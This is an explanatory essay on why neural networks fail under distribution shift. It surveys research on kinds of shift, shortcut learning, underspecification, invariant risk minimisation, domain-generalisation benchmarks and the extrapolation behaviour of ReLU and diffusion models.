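# Why neural networks struggle on unseen distributions, and whether covering nearly all the data is a practical remedy

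## What counts as an unseen distribution

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers for a large set of inputs. People then use the network on other inputs. It tends to do well when these resemble the training inputs and often does badly when they differ systematically, which researchers call *distribution shift*. One proposed remedy is to train on data that covers so much of the world that little remains unseen. Whether that is practical depends partly on what "unseen" means, and people use the word in several ways.

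*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) tested AlexNet, an early image classifier, on sketches. AlexNet had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that is a standard training set for image classifiers. To build the test set, the researchers searched Google Images for a "sketch of" each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, discarded irrelevant results by hand and kept 50 black-and-white pictures per category. AlexNet classified 12% of the 50,000 sketches correctly. Random guessing would get 0.1%, so some of what it learned from the photographs carried over. It labelled a stethoscope a hook and, with 74% confidence, an Afghan hound a mop. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network was responding to local detail, such as a curve or a patch of shaggy texture, and missing the overall shape.

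Other classifiers share AlexNet's weakness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that classifiers trained only on ImageNet typically lose more than half their accuracy on shifted versions of the test, while CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, loses much less.

### Training and test distributions

The training distribution, p_train(x, y), gives the probability that an input *x* (here, a picture) appears in the training data with the correct answer *y* (its category). The test distribution, p_test(x, y), gives the same probability for the data on which people test or use the model. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If the process that gathered the photographs could never have returned a pencil drawing, pencil drawings lie outside the training support. Support depends on everything the process could have produced, and the files on disk are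 only a finite sample of that.

Textbook machine learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Under that assumption, a model that scores well on a large enough set of fresh examples will score about as well in use. Ordinary generalisation means doing well on new samples from the same distribution. Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when the training and test distributions, p_train and p_test, differ, and OOD generalisation means doing well despite that difference. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms this way.

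Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly all real use is out-of-distribution. The computer scientist Sara Beery told students in a 2024 lecture at MIT that the i.i.d. assumption "is never true in the real world". Her example was a model trained on street images of Cambridge in one season, which begins to fail when there is snow on the ground. A new camera on the mapping car would also change the distribution. These differences range from harmless to ruinous, so the label "OOD" is of little use to an engineer without a description of what changed and by how much.

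### What can change

Any joint distribution of inputs x and answers y factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is for that input. It also factors as p(y) · p(x | y). In the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

- In *covariate shift* the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers does not. Tamang and colleagues give the case of a classifier that has met dogs sitting on grass and then gets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. It is still a dog. The ImageNet sketches are a covariate shift too.
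- In *label shift* the proportions of the answers change, while the inputs belonging to each answer look the same as before. A classifier of hair colour built from photographs of Italians will meet many more blond people in Norway.
- In *concept shift* the rule itself changes, so that the same input calls for a different answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, has a neat example: "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

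Label shift also changes the best guess for an ambiguous picture. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y), so a change in the class proportions p(y) changes p(y | x) too. For example, hair that looks dark blond in poor light is more likely to be blond in Norway than in Italy. A developer who knows the new proportions can correct for this without collecting new photographs, which is not true of concept shift.

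Papers use different names for these shifts. The language review uses "label shift" for a changed rule. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift", and include under it the arrival of a category that was absent from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Real cases also mix the kinds. For example, a move to another country can change the inputs, the proportions and some of the rules together. Wang and colleagues cite formal impossibility results to argue that there is nothing to learn from if nothing limits how the two distributions differ, so every method for coping with shift relies on some assumption about what stays the same.

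### Four senses of "unseen"

When a model is said to fail on "unseen" data, "unseen" can mean any of four things, and more training data helps much more with some than with others.

The mildest case is a new example of a familiar kind, such as another daylight photograph of a golden retriever. No network has trained on that exact picture, but ordinary generalisation is enough to handle it.

A finite training set can also miss rare kinds of example, which lie within the support of the training distribution but have low probability. If a kind of image has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each draw, a training set of a million images has about a 37% chance of containing none. More data from the same source does help in this case, but slowly, because most of each new batch repeats what the model already handles.

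Data can also be unseen because it combines familiar parts in a new way. A training set may include thousands of images of dogs, and many of raincoats and night scenes, but none of a dog in a raincoat at night. *Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle such cases by recombining elements learned separately, and researchers test for it by withholding chosen combinations from training. Covering every combination can take far more data than covering every part, since a thousand objects, a hundred settings and twenty visual styles make 1,120 parts but two million combinations. How much data a model needs therefore depends heavily on whether it learns the parts or only the combinations it was given.

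The last case is a new rule linking input to answer, which is concept shift again. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned from a million software reviews in which "it doesn't run" is a complaint. In a mascara review, the same phrase is praise. Another million software reviews cannot teach the model this new rule, because each one is further evidence for the old rule. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that if the same input has one right answer in training and another in testing, and nothing distinguishes the two occasions, no particular decision counts as good generalisation.

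The practical fix is to add the missing information to the input. If each review carries a tag reading "cosmetics" or "software", the two inputs are no longer identical and the contradiction disappears. The concept shift becomes a covariate shift, or no shift at all if the training data contain both tags. Broad training data can therefore deal with a variable rule only if the data include cases that follow the other rule and the input indicates which rule applies. If the rule changes after the data are collected, a dataset of any size will lack cases that follow the new rule.

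### Why "inside the training data" is hard to define

One can picture the training examples as a cloud of points, with familiar inputs inside the cloud and unfamiliar ones outside. The *convex hull* makes this picture exact. It is the set of all weighted averages of the points; for pins on a board, it is the area within a rubber band stretched around them. People commonly call prediction inside the hull *interpolation* and prediction outside it *extrapolation*, and assume that the first is safe and the second risky.

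*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this account fails for images. An image is a point with one coordinate per pixel value, so even the small handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, at 28 by 28 pixels, have 784 dimensions. The paper starts from a 1988 theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of the *N* earlier ones if *N* is greater than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost surely falls outside if *N* is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, but the threshold it implies is about eleven trillion points at 100 dimensions and above 10¹¹⁵ at 784.

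Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 784 dimensions, 99.96% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius. Nearly every point is therefore extreme in some direction, and a point that is more extreme than all earlier points in even one direction lies outside their convex hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly concludes that when data vary in many independent ways, generalisation requires extrapolation even if training and test data come from the same distribution.

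Balestriero and colleagues also checked MNIST and two sets of photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet, because real images are not spread evenly through a ball. They cut larger and larger patches from the centre of each image and counted how many test patches fell inside the hull of the training patches. The share dropped exponentially and was negligible well before the patches reached full size. They then repeated the test on the internal representation of a trained network, which turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull. The share was 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

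The test images that fall outside the hull are ordinary images from the same source as the training images, and networks classify them well. An image can therefore be outside the hull and still be in-distribution and correctly classified. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of generalisation. The result gives no reason to think that networks cope with sketches or any other systematic change. People sometimes cite it as though it did, on the grounds that "everything is extrapolation anyway", but this uses "extrapolation" to mean both a position in pixel space and a change in the source of the data.

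Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the view that networks extrapolate at all. He took the last internal layer of small classifiers, 128 numbers per image, and trained a second network to compress those numbers to a handful and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, preserved the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space the great majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues had earlier given a reason for caution about such findings by showing that popular methods for reducing data to two dimensions make the corners of a many-dimensional cube look enclosed, although no corner lies in the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern, since his compression kept what the classifier needed, but he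 worked only with MNIST and CIFAR-10.

His more useful finding is that closeness to training examples predicted whether the classifier would be right better than hull membership did. This suggests asking how far an input is from the training data rather than whether it falls inside the hull. But distance depends on the representation used to measure it. In raw pixels, a photograph and a sketch of the same hound are far apart. AlexNet's error was presumably to place the sketched hound close to some mops in its internal representation.

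### Models trained on much of the web

A researcher can search ImageNet's training set for drawings, but often cannot inspect the training data of a large language model. The 2022 language review created a category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume, without checking, that training and test data differ, in some cases because developers had not released the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text together, measured how far images picked by its rules overlapped with the training data of open models. It concluded with 95% confidence that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of such models. Its argument about closed models, whose data outsiders cannot inspect, builds on that estimate.

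Even with access to the training data, people would disagree about what counts as inside the distribution. Jeremy Howard, who taught the fast.ai course on machine learning, argued in an interview excerpted in *Podcast: Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026) that language models cannot properly leave their training distribution, but that it is so big that nobody yet knows how much this limits them. When Anthropic's model Claude wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust, he called this interpolation, since compilers and Rust programs were both in the training data. A commenter replied that if "inside" covers everything anyone has written, plus whatever one can form by recombining it at any level of abstraction, it is hard to name anything outside. Someone using that definition could explain any failure afterwards by supposing that the model had left the distribution, but could not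 use it to predict failures.

The objection applies to enthusiasts for coverage as much as to sceptics. With such a loose definition, "the web covers nearly everything" becomes true by stipulation and gives no guidance about where a model will work. But researchers have sometimes checked the training data and found a real gap. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that a search of the model's training images found almost nothing resembling MNIST's handwritten digits. CLIP read the digits with 88% accuracy, worse than a very simple statistical model working from raw pixels. The paper calls it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied dataset makes all data effectively in-distribution.

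A more workable approach is to define unseen data by one named property at a time instead of looking for a single boundary. The language review formalises this by splitting the data on a chosen property, such as sentence length or the presence of a certain construction, so that training and test sets differ in a known respect. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an example. Because true OOD data are hard to define for models with very broad training, researchers trained a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. They then introduced typos into a controlled share of the words, so anyone could check that the property being tested was unseen. The drawback is that the model is so small and narrowly trained that its reaction to typos may be a poor guide to how a system trained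 on millions of misspelled web pages would behave.

The list of relevant properties is also longer for deployed language models than for image classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a benchmark fixes a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. A model can therefore do well on a test that resembles its *pretraining* data (the broad first stage of training, usually on web text) and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes. The test distribution also changes over time, as users adapt their prompts to the answers they get and developers retrain the model on data that its own earlier outputs helped to shape.

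## Why good training results do not settle behaviour on other data

Suppose a training set holds 500 pictures of cows, all on grass, and 500 pictures of camels, all on sand. A network could learn to classify them by the shape of the animal, or it could learn to label a picture "cow" whenever it is mostly green. Both rules get all 1,000 pictures right, so both have zero training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They also agree on new pictures from the same source. They disagree about a cow on a beach, but we can't find out which rule the network learned by testing it only on cows in fields.

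The green background is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used cows and camels as a thought experiment, then built a task called Colored MNIST, in which a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does. A network must decide whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on the digit's shape is right 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test data.

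Anyone choosing between the rules by training accuracy would pick colour. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, where random guessing would score about 50%. Agents that learn from rewards can face the same ambiguity when two different goals lead to the same actions in every training task.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

The ambiguity in the cow example is general. Suppose each input has three yes-or-no features, giving eight possible inputs, and the training set supplies the yes-or-no answers for six. There are four possible pairs of answers for the other two, and all four fit the training data. Whatever a learner predicts for those two inputs, it gets one of them right on average across the four possibilities. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) generalises this result. Averaged evenly over all binary classification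 problems, every learner has 50% accuracy on unseen examples, as stated in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023).

To do better, a learner needs an *inductive bias*. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of the term as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The bias can come from the network's design or from the training algorithm. It can determine, for instance, whether a network continues a trend in a straight line beyond its data.

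Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average have no pattern to learn, so the theorem does not prove that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, although people often cite it as proof. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. If someone labels a thousand pictures by coin flips, the chance that any program could shorten the list of labels by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000, whereas real labels compress well. The researchers also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, which suggests that they are broadly biased towards simple rules and that much real data follows such rules.

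Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a model that can represent a huge range of rules but mildly favours the simpler ones that fit the data. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) reaches the compatible conclusion that a learner can be justified only relative to its assumptions.

For distribution shift, the theorem shows only that the training data alone cannot determine the unseen answers, not that any particular network will get them wrong. But the preference for simplicity that explains success on familiar data does not help much with the cow on the beach, because "green means cow" is a simpler rule than any description of a cow.

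### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. One example is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a five-day period. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected in the ten-day case, compared with about 15% in the five-day case.

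D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures had no detectable relationship to its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with about 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same categories.

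Other applications showed similar differences. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their final training stage, yet their results varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The researchers also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

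However, the seed does not explain most of the lost accuracy. The 50 copies averaged 19.7% on the pixelated pictures. Every copy lost over 50 points, and they differed from each other by only a few. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good models, so their test is conservative. Still, a large loss common to every copy suggests that something pushes them all towards similar bad rules. A larger model, first trained on 300 million other images, reached 55.5% on the same pictures. Its copies still differed, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

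Language models with the same test loss can also behave differently on prompts outside the training distribution. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it has zero probability in both the training and the test data, and the test loss does not depend on how the model completes it. The model still made the counts match in 43.7% of such cases. Two more versions, one trained with helpful extra examples and the other with misleading ones, reached the same minimal test loss as the first, but the three versions completed the rule-breaking prompts very differently.

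Most odd prompts are possible in real text but very rare. The test loss is an average weighted by frequency, so if a model's loss rose by 10 on prompts that make up a billionth of the text, the average would rise by only 0.00000001. Reizinger and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, that for a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, there are other models with almost the same test loss that cannot. The proof constructs these other models by hand and does not show that training would ever produce one. Which model training does produce depends on the inductive bias, and the 43.7% figure suggests that this bias sometimes helps.

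### How gradient descent comes to rely on shortcuts

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A common explanation for shortcuts is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to use whichever predictive feature allows the simpler rule. The dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* connects this bias to network size. A network with more weights than training examples can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to end at a solution that uses little of the network's capacity. For example, detecting a large patch of green takes less capacity than recognising a cow in any pose.

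*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that classifiers can learn shortcuts even when a simple rule predicts the label perfectly. In the tasks it studied, that rule used shape, while the background predicted the label correctly only most of the time. The classifiers still came to rely on the background.

One reason has to do with the order in which training happens, as a small example can show. Each picture has a shape (+1 for cow, −1 for camel) and a background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand), and 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. The classifier multiplies shape by a weight w_s and background by a weight w_b, adds the results, and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive. Both weights start at zero.

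1. At the start every picture has the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. That is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background. After one step the classifier relies on the background 80% as much as on the shape.
2. Cows on sand and camels on grass now have a higher loss than the rest, and they hold w_b back. Under the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, w_b levels off at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), about 1.1.
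3. The shape weight w_s keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because the steps shrink as the loss falls. It grows only as the logarithm of training time. The ratio w_b/w_s falls to a tenth after about 100,000 units of training time, and to a twentieth after about six billion.

Training therefore stops long before the weight on the background reaches zero. In this example, the remaining weight does not harm the classification of an ordinary cow on sand, but it does if the background signal is much stronger than in training or the shape is hard to make out.

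The other reason would remain however long training lasted. Given unlimited time, a linear classifier of this kind ends up with the smallest weights that separate all the examples by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more examples by shape alone takes larger weights, and suspect that bigger datasets contain more hard cases. The background can separate the 90% majority with small weights, leaving only the exceptions to shape, so using both features takes smaller weights than using shape alone. Let R be the size of the weights that shape needs to separate the exceptions, divided by the size it needs to separate all the examples. With the margin and the background signal both set to 1, the background's weight is at least 1 − 2√R. If R is 1/16, the background's weight is at least 0.5, which is enough for swapping grass for sand to remove the whole margin.

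These theorems cover linear classifiers, but the researchers also tested neural networks. They started with balanced data and duplicated the majority pictures until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies added no new information, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut. Adding more pictures from the same source would therefore do little to fix the problem, because the split would still be 90–10.

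### Irrelevant features without a correlation

Nagarajan and colleagues also tinted photographs of cats and dogs, most bluish and a few greenish, with no link between the tint and the animal. When they made every test picture greenish, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced this to a subtle correlation in the colour channels. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that a network can fail this way without any correlation.

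The explanation starts with a single neuron, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. With the widely used ReLU activation, the neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a hypothetical training set, all the pictures of both cows and camels are fairly bright.

1. By chance, the random starting weights make some neurons respond slightly more to cows. Training widens the difference until such a neuron is active for nearly every cow and silent for nearly every camel.
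2. A silent neuron's weights do not change, apart from a slight general shrinkage. This neuron's updates therefore come almost entirely from cows, and each one adds a little of the whole picture to the weights, brightness included.
3. In a network without the ReLU step, the camels would subtract the same amount of brightness and the updates would cancel. Here almost nothing cancels them.
4. In a dark picture, the brightness part of the sum falls. The total can drop below zero, and then the neuron goes silent and its signal for the cow's shape is lost too.

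Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained this way reaches near-zero loss on the training distribution but still has high loss when the distribution shifts. A linear network does not accumulate the irrelevant features. The proof uses a severe shift, in which every irrelevant feature changes sign at once.

They also trained full-sized networks to reproduce CLIP's internal representation of each training image. The new networks had the same design as CLIP, which copes comparatively well with distribution shift. They did about as well as CLIP on familiar data, but on the shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in *effective robustness*, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

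Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for feature contamination, and measurements of the students' neurons fit the theory. But underspecification could produce the same result, because the students matched CLIP only on the training images, and many different networks can do that while disagreeing with CLIP elsewhere. In either case, having good features to copy was not enough. The researchers conjecture that varied pretraining leaves irrelevant features in the network but arranges them so that they interfere less, but they have only preliminary evidence.

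### Changing the training objective

If the training loss does not distinguish shortcuts from reliable features, a different objective might. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using variation within the training data to do this. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, but cows have the same shape in both. Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools all the pictures and so loses this information. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) treats each source as a separate "environment" and searches for features that relate to the label in the same way in each.

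Split the network into Φ, which turns an input into features, and w, which turns features into a prediction, and let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment *e*. IRM then solves this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every training environment *e*.

In Colored MNIST this condition rules out colour. Colour alone justifies odds of 4 to 1 in one training environment and 9 to 1 in the other, so no single w is best in both. Shape alone justifies odds of 3 to 1 in both. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

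minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test data, where ordinary training scored 17.1%.

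The mathematical guarantee is much narrower than this result might suggest, because it covers only linear models and can require the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 fails on variants of the same task, most clearly when colour is the reliable feature and the digit is not.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, then tested the method harder in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several "domains". PACS, for example, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and compared ERM with eight special methods. Every method got the same networks, the same image alterations during training and the same number of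 attempts at tuning its settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. They also compared ways of choosing the settings, including one that uses data from the test domain.

| Method | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain | All seven datasets, tuned on training domains | All seven datasets, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
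| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

CORAL, which makes the statistics of the features match across domains, had the best average when tuned on the training domains, 0.2 points above ERM. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any way of tuning. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers tuned it on the test domain, using information that a developer facing an unknown shift does not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that special methods can outperform ERM, but they note that each one assumes a different kind of stability across domains, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance.

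Work from 2025 and 2026 has not clearly shown that specialised methods beat ordinary training by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) describes well-tuned ERM as a robust baseline that earlier methods do not consistently beat. Its own method ranks first or second on real images, but it was tuned on the test domain, a practice Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject for benchmarking. *PAPT++* (2026) compares ERM with eight specialised methods when only one training domain is available. ERM averages 68.9%, and the others range from 68.6% to 69.2%. However, a single training domain gives methods that rely on comparing domains little to compare.

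*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) provides the best evidence of progress, listing 87.3% on PACS for a method called GMoE and 83.8% for ERM. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already got 85.7% from ERM in 2020, so the gain over a well-tuned baseline is closer to 1.6 points. GMoE also changes the network by dividing it into specialised parts, so the gain may not come from the training objective.

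*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of two to four points from a new causal method when the researchers froze most of the network. When they trained the whole network and tested on the photographs in PACS, the method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest domain in PACS, so these similar scores do not show whether the method would help with sketches.

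### Where the missing information can come from

Many rules fit the same training data, so something else has to favour the right one. A developer can supply this as an inductive bias. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that colour was irrelevant in Colored MNIST, so they could remove it. Ordinary training then reached 73.0% on the test data, better than IRM. Randomly altering the colours of training pictures works in a similar way, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this a form of "feature removal". Removing features helps only if the developer guesses correctly which ones will change.

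More varied data can supply the information without such a guess. A single cow on sand stops "green means cow" from fitting the training set perfectly, but a network can still rely on green, as the example with one cow in ten on sand showed. How often the unusual cases appear therefore matters too. Zhang and colleagues call pretraining on more diverse data the most effective way so far to improve performance under shift, and add that it works partly by expanding the training distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say of their own benchmark that the easiest way to get a classifier that recognises cartoons is to collect and label a few cartoons.

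## Values, lengths and combinations absent from training

Collecting a few examples of whatever is missing, as with the cartoons, cannot cover every case, because quantities have no upper limit, a text can always be longer, and familiar things combine in far more ways than anyone can photograph. Whether the network handles the remaining cases correctly depends on what it computes for inputs outside its training data.

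### Beyond the range of the data

Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −2 and 2. Each of its ReLU neurons outputs zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other. The sum of these outputs is a chain of straight segments, and training positions the bends to fit the examples. The chain can follow the curve closely between −2 and 2, but beyond the last bend in either direction it is a single straight line.

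Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent straighten out quickly along any direction from the origin. The slope approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The researchers then trained networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, straight lines fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

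The slope of x² at x = 2 is 4. If a network trained on x² between −2 and 2 continues at that slope beyond 2, it computes 4x − 4, and its error is x² − (4x − 4) = (x − 2)². It outputs 8 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 36 instead of 100 at x = 10. Another million examples between −2 and 2 would improve the fit inside that interval but leave the error at x = 10 about the same. Extending the examples to x = 5 would reduce that error from 64 to 25, because the straight line would begin at x = 5 instead of x = 2.

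Straight-line extrapolation can be correct if the true rule is linear and the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that the network learns a linear rule everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied. For example, a model of delivery costs trained only on two-kilogram parcels cannot learn from them how much an extra kilogram adds to the cost. The researchers compare this to a set of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features, and therefore some directions, are missing.

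A designer can also build the right curve into the network. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a squaring function, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic rules well, although a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. The same idea explains why some networks can find shortest routes on maps larger than any in their training data. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the distance to that neighbour and the length of the connecting road, then taking the smallest total. If the designer builds in the step that picks the smallest total, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. This approach requires the designer to know a good deal about the answer in advance.

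Photographs seldom contain values outside the training range, because pixel values have fixed limits and only the pattern changes. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) found that, across eight datasets of images and text, predictions tended to move towards a constant as the test data became less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without using the input. If three quarters of the training pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, that prediction is "75% cat, 25% dog".

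Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the following process:

1. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights. After training, the grid responds strongly only to a limited set of patterns, mostly those that training inputs produce.
2. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer.
3. Each layer also adds fixed numbers, called biases, that do not depend on the input. Once the signal has faded, the biases determine most of the output, and together they come close to the best constant guess.

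This is compatible with the straight lines in the x² example, because the input there grows without limit, while the theory of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs within a ball of fixed size. The drift is only a tendency, and the researchers report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to cause errors. AlexNet's confident labelling of a sketched hound as a mop looks like another exception.

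### Sizes, positions and counts in generated images

Image generators are far more complex than the x² network, but they have similar trouble at the edge of their data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test bed called the Visual Generative Lab. It studies diffusion models, which start from random noise and produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each model was small, with about 22 million weights, and learned one skill from scratch using 10,000 simple drawings of 64 by 64 pixels. The model received the desired value as a number, such as a radius of 12 pixels. The researchers drew the training images with a program, so they knew exactly which values were missing.

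| Skill | Values in training | Values tested outside that range | Accuracy on trained values | Accuracy on values in between | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a circle | Radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position of a circle | A central square 36 pixels wide | At least 4 pixels outside the square | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
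| Rotation of an arrow | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 100% | not applicable | 52.5% |

The 51.5% for size covers both radii close to the training range, where the models almost always succeeded, and radii further out, where they always failed. Every model drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels, and every model failed from 27. The limit depended on the training data. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels succeeded up to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded up to at least 32. Position accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the square to 11% at 5.8. Still, the models did more than copy the nearest trained value, which would have scored 7.1% on size and zero on position and count.

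Models trained on identical data also differed widely outside the training range. Sethi and colleagues trained ten rotation models that varied only in random seed. All ten were equally accurate inside the range. Outside it, four had an average error below 2°, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows near 0°. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in image classifiers, but in the rotation experiment the missing values are known. The count result is similarly unstable, since one of the three models failed on every new number except zero.

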